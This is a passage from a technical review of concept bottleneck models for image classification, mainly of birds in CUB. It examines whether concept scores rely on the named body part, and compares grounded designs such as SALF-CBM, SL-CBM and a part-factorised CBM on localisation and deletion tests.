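Schwalbe and colleagues highlight poorer detection of wild animals on roads as a safety concern, but they measured only a small effect. With the standard method, the IoU on roads was 2.2% lower for elephants, 1.5% lower for black bears and 0.9% lower for red foxes, but 0.7% higher for wild boar. Indoor scenes were much harder for all four animals. The evidence for background bias in general is stronger than for this example.

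Training on random backgrounds improved performance on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original images. One new background per training image worked about as well as 32. Some drops in performance remained after this training, which suggests that the background also affects the networks' own features.

These embeddings are not CBMs, but a post-hoc CBM also adds a simple concept layer to a trained network. The embeddings were trained with the outline of each object. A CBM trained on whole-image labels lacks that information, so it is likely to be at least as vulnerable.

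### The audit with small patches

A wide receptive field lets a concept score depend on the head, the background and everything else in the image. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this matters in their audit of CUB models, where the workers' concept labels alone supported a species accuracy of only 37.5%, although many CBMs exceed 70%.

To find the source of the extra accuracy, they trained models on class-level concept labels without any training on species. Each concept score was the best match between a learned concept vector and the features at any position in the image. One model took its features from a ResNet-50, whose receptive field covers the whole image, and the others used BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch. The researchers then froze the concept scores and trained a linear classifier to predict species from them.

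| Network | Patch behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a small patch. But some of the lost information was legitimate, since a patch of 33 pixels may be too small to show the shape of a wing. BagNets also differ from ResNets in more than patch size, as the researchers acknowledge.

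They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% available from the workers' labels. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the patch-based model gets much of its information from the wrong part of the bird, and its scores supported only 25% accuracy when they trained it on instance-level labels.

Training the patch-based model on concepts and species together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Even with small patches, training on the species changed what the concept scores measured.

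The audit measured how much the scores reveal about the species in ordinary photographs, while the experiments on triangles and squares measured leakage, the largest change that a deliberate alteration can cause. The audit's results therefore need not conflict with the finding by Raman and colleagues that depth increased leakage even when they kept the receptive field constant. The drawings also had independent concepts and no species to recognise, so the audit is more relevant to a CBM trained on birds.

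Small patches also show where each score comes from. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), about 0.95 at the loose threshold for both kinds of labels, falls at the strict one to 0.42 for class-level and 0.48 for instance-level labels. Those averages conceal large differences between parts:

| Part | PCK at 0.15, class-level labels | PCK at 0.15, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
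| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With class-level labels, the model used the head in place of the wing and the tail. Instance-level labels greatly improved the results for wings and bodies, but tails and legs still scored no higher than a random point would, about 0.07. Restricting the model to small patches limits how much of the image can influence a score, but the labels still determine which patch the model uses.

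Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept names and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the patch-based model with class-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by about 0.28. Most of the effect came from the head, where blurring lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

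The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, barely changed when the named part was blurred. They fell by 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random area and 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user would see a different species with almost the same concept scores, and could not tell from them why the prediction had changed.

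The CEM can do this because it predicts the species from the concept vectors, which contain more information than the displayed scores. With class-level labels, the full model classified 76.9% of the birds correctly, while a linear classifier that used only the CEM's concept scores reached 69.7%. With instance-level labels, the accuracies were 67.5% and 52.2%.

### Whether using context is a fault

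A person can often infer a hidden part from the rest of the image. Whether a CBM should do the same depends on what its score is supposed to mean. A score for "orange legs" could mean that this kind of duck has orange legs, or that orange legs are visible in the image. The bill and plumage are good evidence for the first, even when the legs are under water, but not for the second. A CBM trained on CUB's class-level labels learns the first meaning, but someone who reads the score as a reason for the prediction will probably assume the second. Raman and colleagues note that, when the tail is hidden, a model has to use something else, such as the colour of the chest, to predict the tail's colour.

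A stronger defence of extra information is that a list of concepts is rarely complete. If the list for a set of animals leaves out "scales", a model limited to the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that in such cases a useful model needs information from outside the concepts. He also helped develop the locality measures.

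He calls the extra information benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the class, X the image, C the true concepts and R the part of the model's representation that is left over for other information. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where I(Y; R | C) is the information that R provides about the class once the concepts are known. R should therefore supply whatever the image reveals about the class that the concepts do not. The second condition, which he calls localisation, is that the information each concept adds about the class should sit in its own component of the representation, so that a person can correct it without disturbing the rest. This is a location inside the model, not in the image.

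To encourage both, he adds a training term that penalises errors in the predicted class when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a CBM with 500 extra unnamed numbers alongside its concept scores. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM without the extra numbers. Both models predicted concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

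The model and the independent CBM also shared an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the claim that leakage makes such models less interpretable cannot be tested without a measurable definition of interpretability.

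His results are a good argument for giving a CBM a separate channel for information that its concepts do not cover. A user can then see how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts and how much from the unnamed numbers. But the results do not justify computing "black tail" from the head, because that puts information about the head under a name that describes the tail.

The two conditions cannot detect this fault because they compare the model's representation with labels, without reference to pixels. With class-level labels, a "black tail" score computed from the head can match the label as well as one computed from the tail, so both could satisfy the conditions. Masking the tail tests for the fault by showing whether the score changes.

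Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, but they want researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. When a part is hidden, this would mean telling the user that the model inferred the concept from the rest of the bird. The user cannot tell this from a single concept score, because a 0.9 for "orange legs" looks the same whether the legs are visible or under water.

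## Models that build location into the concept score

Some newer CBMs make location part of how they compute or train each concept score. The score may be the average of a map, or it may depend on features from a single body part. Developers of these models often call them grounded. In tests against human annotations, several of the models place more heat on the named part, usually with little loss of accuracy. It is much less certain that the pixels there produce the score. Deleting the named part from CUB photographs lowered the concept scores by only about a tenth in one design and a fifth in another.

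*Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists three places where an ordinary CBM can wrongly locate a concept such as "black tail": the background, the whole object and a different part of the object. A design that prevents one of these errors can still allow the others.

### Boxes as training labels

VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an open-vocabulary detector to search the training images for each concept, and the detector's boxes supply the labels for training the concept layer. According to *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026), this is meant to stop the model from reporting concepts that are not present. The finished model still computes its scores from features of the whole image.

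Jeon and colleagues compared VLG-CBM with the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues. They used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to check whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were present in the photograph. On CUB, GPT-4o confirmed 68.2% of VLG-CBM's concepts and 44.7% of the label-free CBM's. VLG-CBM did worse on location. The area that Grad-CAM highlighted contained a human-marked point on the right part for 53.8% of its concepts, compared with 65.3% for the label-free CBM. Training on boxes therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to detect concepts but not to locate them. VLG-CBM was also more accurate, at 76.5% compared with 73.2% for the label-free CBM.

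### Scores computed from a map

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) present SALF-CBM, a model that computes a map for each concept inside the bottleneck and needs no human concept labels. To make its training targets, they draw one red circle at a time, with a radius of 32 pixels, at each position in a 7 × 7 grid over a training image. CLIP tends to focus on a circled area, so the target for each position is CLIP's score for how well the circled image matches a concept's text, such as "black tail". This takes 49 CLIP calculations per image, or about 63 million for ImageNet, but it only has to be done once.

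A small layer then turns the features in each cell of the network's last feature map into concept values. For each concept and cell, the training objective compares the model's values with the CLIP targets across all training images, using the same cubed similarity as the label-free CBM. The model pools each concept's values across the cells into one score, and a linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

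If the pooling is a plain average, SALF-CBM calculates concept scores in the same way as a label-free CBM built on a ResNet with global average pooling, for which Grad-CAM already gives an exact cell-by-cell map. SALF-CBM differs in its training, which uses 49 targets for each concept and image instead of one.

Training on those targets has two weaknesses. CLIP still processes the whole photograph, so a circle on the water beside a swimming duck may get a fairly high score for "orange legs" because the image shows a duck. The objective also standardises each cell separately across photographs. Suppose the targets for "black tail" in two photographs are 0.20 and 0.24 at a cell of sky, and 0.22 and 0.26 at the cell with the tail. After standardisation the two pairs are identical, so the objective does not directly reward the model for scoring the tail higher than the sky within one photograph.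 The model can still learn to do so, because it uses the same layer for every cell and tails appear in different cells in different photographs.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested how well their model locates whole objects. They trained a separate version whose concepts were the ImageNet class names, and compared its maps with outlines of the main object in 4,276 photographs. The mean IoU was 58.3%, against 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for the best of the other methods. These results give little information about parts such as beaks or tails, but they suggest that Grad-CAM works better on a ResNet than on a vision transformer. Gandelsman and colleagues had found a mean IoU of 44.5% for Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, using the same number of ImageNet photographs.

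SALF-CBM classified 74.35% of the CUB birds correctly, almost the same as the label-free CBM (74.31%) and 1.6 points below the original network with a similarly sparse final layer. On ImageNet it reached 75.3%, ahead of both the label-free CBM (72.0%) and the original network (74.4%).

A user can also edit the maps. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the values for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the region of the lights, and the prediction became correct. With average pooling, however, the final layer receives only each map's average, so raising the same number of cells in the sky by the same amount would also have corrected the prediction.

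Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, also compute the score from a map, but they force the map to be compact. Their method finds the map's highest cell, at position (μ₁, μ₂), and multiplies every cell (u, v) by

exp(−[(u − μ₁)² + (v − μ₂)²] / 2σ²)

before averaging. With σ = 1, a neighbouring cell keeps 61% of its value and a cell three steps away keeps about 1%. The mask is absent at first, then shrinks as σ falls during training, and an additional loss penalises heat outside it.

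This needs no region labels, but it does not move the peak to the right part. If the network has already learned to infer tail colour from the head, the mask will shrink around the head. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when there are spurious correlations, and that it does not suit concepts that fill much of the image, such as background.

They checked the maps of 278 part-related attributes against CUB's keypoints. Their error measure compares each map with a copy that keeps only the heat near the true keypoint, and it fell from 6.89 without the mask to 0.96 with it. Weaker maps also lower this error, and total activation fell by a third. If the measure squares the differences, the weaker activation alone would reduce the error to about 3.1, so the rest of the improvement probably comes from heat lying closer to the keypoints. Accuracy on CUB was 76.1%, compared with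 76.7% for an ordinary network, and the gap was larger on ImageNet (73.6% against 76.4%).

### A map beside a summary of the whole image

In SL-CBM, the map supplies only part of the concept score. Zhang and colleagues apply a small layer to the patch tokens of a CLIP vision transformer to get a map for each concept. They also compare the class token, which summarises the whole image, with each concept. A cross-attention module combines the maps with these similarities to produce the concept scores. A score for "tail" can therefore be high because of the class token even if the map for "tail" is nearly empty.

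Training requires human labels for the concepts in each image, but no masks. Besides the usual losses for classes and concepts, Zhang and colleagues add an entropy loss. As they write the formula, it converts the concept values at each position into probabilities p₁, p₂, … and penalises

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy at a position is 0.69 if the probability is split equally between "tail" and "wing", and 0 if it is all on "tail". The loss therefore pushes the probability at each position toward a few concepts, though not necessarily the right ones. When the weight on this loss was too large, the maps became so sparse that the model learned poorly.

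An optional contrastive loss makes the concept representations of images from the same class more alike and those from different classes less alike. Zhang and colleagues call this loss essential in their conclusion, but its default weight is zero. In their experiments, adding it made class accuracy, IoU and Dice less stable.

They tested the maps against the human masks in RIVAL-10. The main rival, CSS, is a CBM built on the same kind of transformer.

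| Model | Concept IoU | Dice | Compact IoU | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 17.1% | 25.8% | 39.3% | 98.7% |
| SL-CBM | 16.2% | 24.4% | 44.6% | 99.1% |

SL-CBM leads only on compact IoU, which ignores the parts of a mask that the map misses, although Zhang and colleagues write that it surpasses the other methods. The comparison is also uneven because the CSS maps come from Grad-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues call unreliable on these transformers. So CSS may use better-located evidence than its maps show.

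On CUB, the researchers tested the maps by masking the images with them and measuring the effect on the class probability, rather than by comparing the maps with keypoints. SL-CBM had the best Average Drop and Average Gain. It classified 60.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 58.9% and 51.2% for the two other models on the same ResNet-18. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones improved its class predictions, whereas the same corrections worsened those of the other two models. This suggests that SL-CBM's scores match the named concepts more closely, but the corrections are class-level, so they also reveal the species, and they do not test location.

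### Training the Grad-CAM map itself

The locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues computes its concept scores in the ordinary way, by averaging the last feature map and applying a linear layer. It adds location through a loss that pushes each concept's Grad-CAM map towards a target.

To make the target, they cut the image into patches and use CLIP to score each patch separately against every concept. A crop of a bird's tail leaves out the head, which would still be visible in SALF-CBM's circled photographs. On CUB, they keep the seven highest-scoring concepts for each patch.

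Each concept also has a prototype, a learned vector that represents its typical local features. The model compares each cell with the prototypes of that cell's seven concepts, combines the prototypes according to their similarity to the cell, and predicts the class from the result. This side task trains the prototypes to match visual features that recur across images. The three most similar prototypes in each cell determine the target, which the loss compares with the concept's Grad-CAM map, including the negative values that Grad-CAM normally removes.

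The researchers marked parts by hand with points and boxes in a sample of photographs, and used Grad-CAM to find the area each model highlighted. They also blacked out the boxes and measured how much of the concept score remained. All these tests used only concepts that GPT-4o judged to be present.

| Dataset | Model | Area contains the point | IoU with the box | Share of the box covered | Score left after deletion |
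|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% | 87.2% |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 22.7% | 30.6% | 90.4% |
| CUB | Locality-aware CBM | 72.4% | 29.7% | 51.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 56.9% | 26.3% | 40.8% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet animals | VLG-CBM | 54.8% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet animals | Locality-aware CBM | 82.4% | 28.6% | 70.1% | 88.4% |

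The locality-aware CBM leads in every column, but some of its advantage seems to come from highlighting a larger area, which is more likely to contain the point and covers more of the box. On CUB, its IoU of 29.7% and coverage of 51.2% imply a highlighted area about 1.2 times the size of the box, with about 42% of that area inside the box. The same calculation for the label-free CBM gives an area about 0.7 times the size of the box, with about 53% inside. These figures are approximate because they treat averages as if they came from one image. The improvement is clearer on photographs of cars, where the IoU rises from 18.2% to 30.4% and the implied share of the highlighted area inside the box also increases.

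The deletion test doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, so it is better evidence about the scores. Deleting the named part lowered the locality-aware CBM's scores more than those of the other models on all four datasets, though the absolute effect was still small. The reported ratios and differences imply that its average score on CUB, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.85 to 0.68. With the part deleted, the label-free CBM still scored it at about 0.75 and VLG-CBM at about 0.81. On photographs of skin disease, where the box covered the lesion, the locality-aware CBM's score fell further, from about 0.80 to 0.52.

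Jeon and colleagues deleted only the named part. They did not test deleting an equally large area elsewhere, so the larger drop could partly reflect their model's greater sensitivity to any black patch. Raman and colleagues ran a similar control on CUB and found almost no difference between deleting the right part and deleting another.

In another of the tests on CUB, the ten prototypes most similar to a marked point included one for the right part 66.5% of the time. If the concepts were divided evenly among the 12 body parts on the researchers' list, ten random prototypes would include one for the right part about 58% of the time. The test is therefore too lenient to show much, even though some correct matches weren't counted because a concept such as "solid orange feather" did not name the marked part.

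The extra training reduced accuracy only slightly. The model classified 75.2% of the CUB birds correctly, which places it between the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not well suited to detailed concepts. Reducing the patches from 56 to 32 pixels wide made the maps worse, which they attribute to CLIP's difficulty recognising parts in small crops.

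### The right part of the wrong object

A correct match between a concept name and an image region can still mislead if the region belongs to an object other than the one being classified. In a photograph of an angler holding a fish, "rounded head" might match the angler's head instead of the fish's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the object-aware CBM in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* to exclude such matches.

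The model makes a map for each description, such as "head: streamlined front profile", by comparing the text with every position in the image. It smooths the map using neighbouring positions and related concepts. A separate module predicts a mask of the main object, and the model multiplies the map by this mask and pools the result to get the concept score. Suppose that, in a photo of an angler and a fish, the map for "rounded head" is 0.8 on the angler's head and 0.3 on the fish's, and the mask is 0.1 on the angler and 0.9 on the fish. The products are 0.08 and 0.27, so the fish's head contributes more to the score than the angler's.

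The mask addresses errors from the background and other objects, but not errors within the object, since it includes both the fish's head and its tail.

This design needs more annotation than the others. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* trains both modules on human-annotated part masks, for 25 kinds of object from PartImageNet and for the first 70 species of CUB. GPT-5 wrote the attributes, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The attributes describe a species or a group of species, so they have the same weakness as class-level labels: the test can show that the model locates "streaked head" on the head, but not that the head of a particular bird is streaked.

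The researchers tested the maps against human-annotated part masks with three levels of help. They report the harmonic mean of two IoU scores, one for kinds of object seen in training and one for unseen kinds. This mean is low if either score is low.

| What the model receives | PartImageNet photographs | CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask and class name | 51.4% | 33.9% |
| Object mask only | 37.0% | 24.7% |
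| Neither | 35.7% | 20.8% |

Removing the class name reduced the score far more than removing the true object mask. The model therefore locates the object fairly well but is worse at selecting the right part description from many. With no help, a version using standard CLIP scored 22.9% and 9.8%, clearly below the full model. In a simpler test using only part names, such as "head" or "wing", *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports an IoU of 46.5% on PartImageNet and 30.9% on CUB without help.

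Using only concept scores from the patches, with ten concepts per species, the classifier identified 63.3% of the CUB birds. That is about ten points below the label-free CBM, though the networks and concept lists differ. The same classifier with standard CLIP reached 67.8%, so the better maps did not improve classification on CUB. In another reported result, the object-aware CBM reached 72.4% with about 20 active concepts per image.

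### One body part for each attribute

Ramachandram ties each attribute to one body part or to the whole bird. His part-factorised CBM uses DINOv3, a vision transformer whose weights stay fixed, to turn a photograph into 32 × 32 patch tokens. Twelve learned queries, one for each body part, such as the beak, wing or tail, combine information from these patches into 12 part tokens. A fixed table assigns each attribute to a token. All 40 tail attributes use the tail token, and 19 attributes for size and overall shape use a separate token for the whole bird.

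The attention that part p gives to patch n depends on

S(p, n) = (q_p · k_n)/√d + log(g_n + 10⁻⁶) − ‖φ_n − μ_p‖² / 2σ_p²

The first term measures how well the patch's features k_n match the part's query q_p, where d is the dimension of both vectors. The second uses g_n, the estimated probability that the patch belongs to the bird, to suppress the background. The third gives higher scores to patches whose position φ_n is near the part's usual position μ_p. At the starting value of σ = 5, a patch ten patches away from μ_p gets about a seventh of the weight it would get at μ_p. A softmax turns the values of S into weights that add up to 1.

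Birds face in different directions, so a tail's usual position is not enough to find it. In training images where a person has marked a part's keypoint, a further loss therefore pulls the centre of that part's attention towards the keypoint. Ramachandram varied the number of such images and measured how often, in test photographs, the patch with the most attention lay within one patch of the keypoint.

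| Training images with keypoints | Attention on the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 (0.5%) | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 (1%) | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 (5%) | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (100%) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Keypoints for only 27 images gave three quarters of the pointing accuracy of full supervision. The test is also strict, since it allows a distance of one patch, about 3% of the image's width. Saralajew and colleagues allowed 15%, although they cropped their images around the bird. Keypoints generated automatically from clusters of similar patches worked much worse, reaching 21.4% at best, partly because some clusters matched branches or fences.

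Better-located attention did not reduce accuracy here, and the species results improved slightly. But all these figures come from versions of the same CBM, so they do not show how much accuracy the concept bottleneck itself loses compared with an ordinary classifier on DINOv3. The design also needs a list of parts and a table assigning concepts to them, and Ramachandram recommends it mainly for images of a single object in a fairly standard pose.

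The pointing test measures the attention of a part token, not the evidence for an individual attribute, so "black tail" and "brown tail" always have the same map. In one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the attention was on the right regions, but the model gave three wrong attributes a probability of at least 0.97. The map can at least rule out one explanation for such errors, that the model attended to the wrong part.

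### Information from outside the highlighted region

Ramachandram describes grounding in his model as a structural guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to tokens. The score for "black tail" uses only the tail token, so changing the beak token cannot affect it. Changing the beak's pixels could still affect it, because DINOv3 passes information between patches before the part queries select any of them, so the patch over the tail may contain information about the beak.

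Suppose the tail token gives "black tail" a score of 0.90, of which 0.10 comes from the tail's pixels and 0.80 from information the backbone copied from the head. The attention map lies entirely on the tail, so it passes any keypoint test. Yet deleting the tail would lower the score only to 0.80, while deleting the head would lower it to 0.10.

Ramachandram's results suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Without keypoints, the model's attention was rarely on the right part, but it predicted the concepts almost as well as with full keypoint supervision (an average AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 75.7%). The unsupervised tail token may have gathered information from a wide area that included the tail, or the patches it used may already have contained information about the whole bird.

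He also compared joint training with a sequential version in which errors in predicting the species could not change the concept scores. With sequential training, species accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.1%, and pointing accuracy from 70.8% to 64.2%. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly destroyed the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's. Ramachandram concludes that joint training encodes extra information about the species in the exact size of the scores. A model can therefore attend to the right part more often even though its scores are less informative about the attributes they are meant to measure.

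The same mixing affects the other designs, whether they use a ResNet or a vision transformer. In one version of SALF-CBM, Benou and Riklin Raviv also attach the class token to every patch, so each cell of the concept map is computed partly from a summary of the whole photograph. Leaving the class token out slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet when the final layer was not sparse.

Training a model on a map can also make its evaluation circular. The locality-aware CBM learns to produce good Grad-CAM maps, and Jeon and colleagues then use Grad-CAM to compare it with models without this training. The human points and boxes keep the test from being completely circular, since a map can match CLIP's target and still miss the box. But the network can satisfy the loss either by using the tail's pixels or by moving information about the head into the tail's cell, and Grad-CAM would show the same improvement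 in both cases. For SALF-CBM, agreement with the CLIP targets would show only that training had succeeded, because any mistakes CLIP made about the circled images would be in both the map and the target.

The published tests therefore support different claims:

| Model | Human annotations used to test location | Test of which pixels affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | Points and boxes for parts, using Grad-CAM | Deletion of the named part |
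| SALF-CBM | Outlines of whole objects | None reported |
| Wan and colleagues' CBM | Keypoints for parts | None reported |
| SL-CBM | Concept masks on RIVAL-10 | Masking with the model's own maps, measured on the class probability |
| Locality-aware CBM | Points and boxes for parts, using Grad-CAM | Deletion of the named part |
| Object-aware CBM | Masks of parts | None reported |
| Part-factorised CBM | Keypoints for parts | None reported |

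A deletion test for the part-factorised CBM would be straightforward, since CUB's keypoints already mark the tail. The tail has to be removed from the photograph before DINOv3 processes it. Removing the tail's patch tokens afterwards would leave any information about the tail in other patches' tokens, and would also remove any information about the head that the tail's tokens contained. Blacking out an equally large area of the head would serve as the control. A backbone restricted to small patches, like the one Saralajew and colleagues used, would prevent most of this mixing between patches, but it reduced species accuracy considerably in their experiments.
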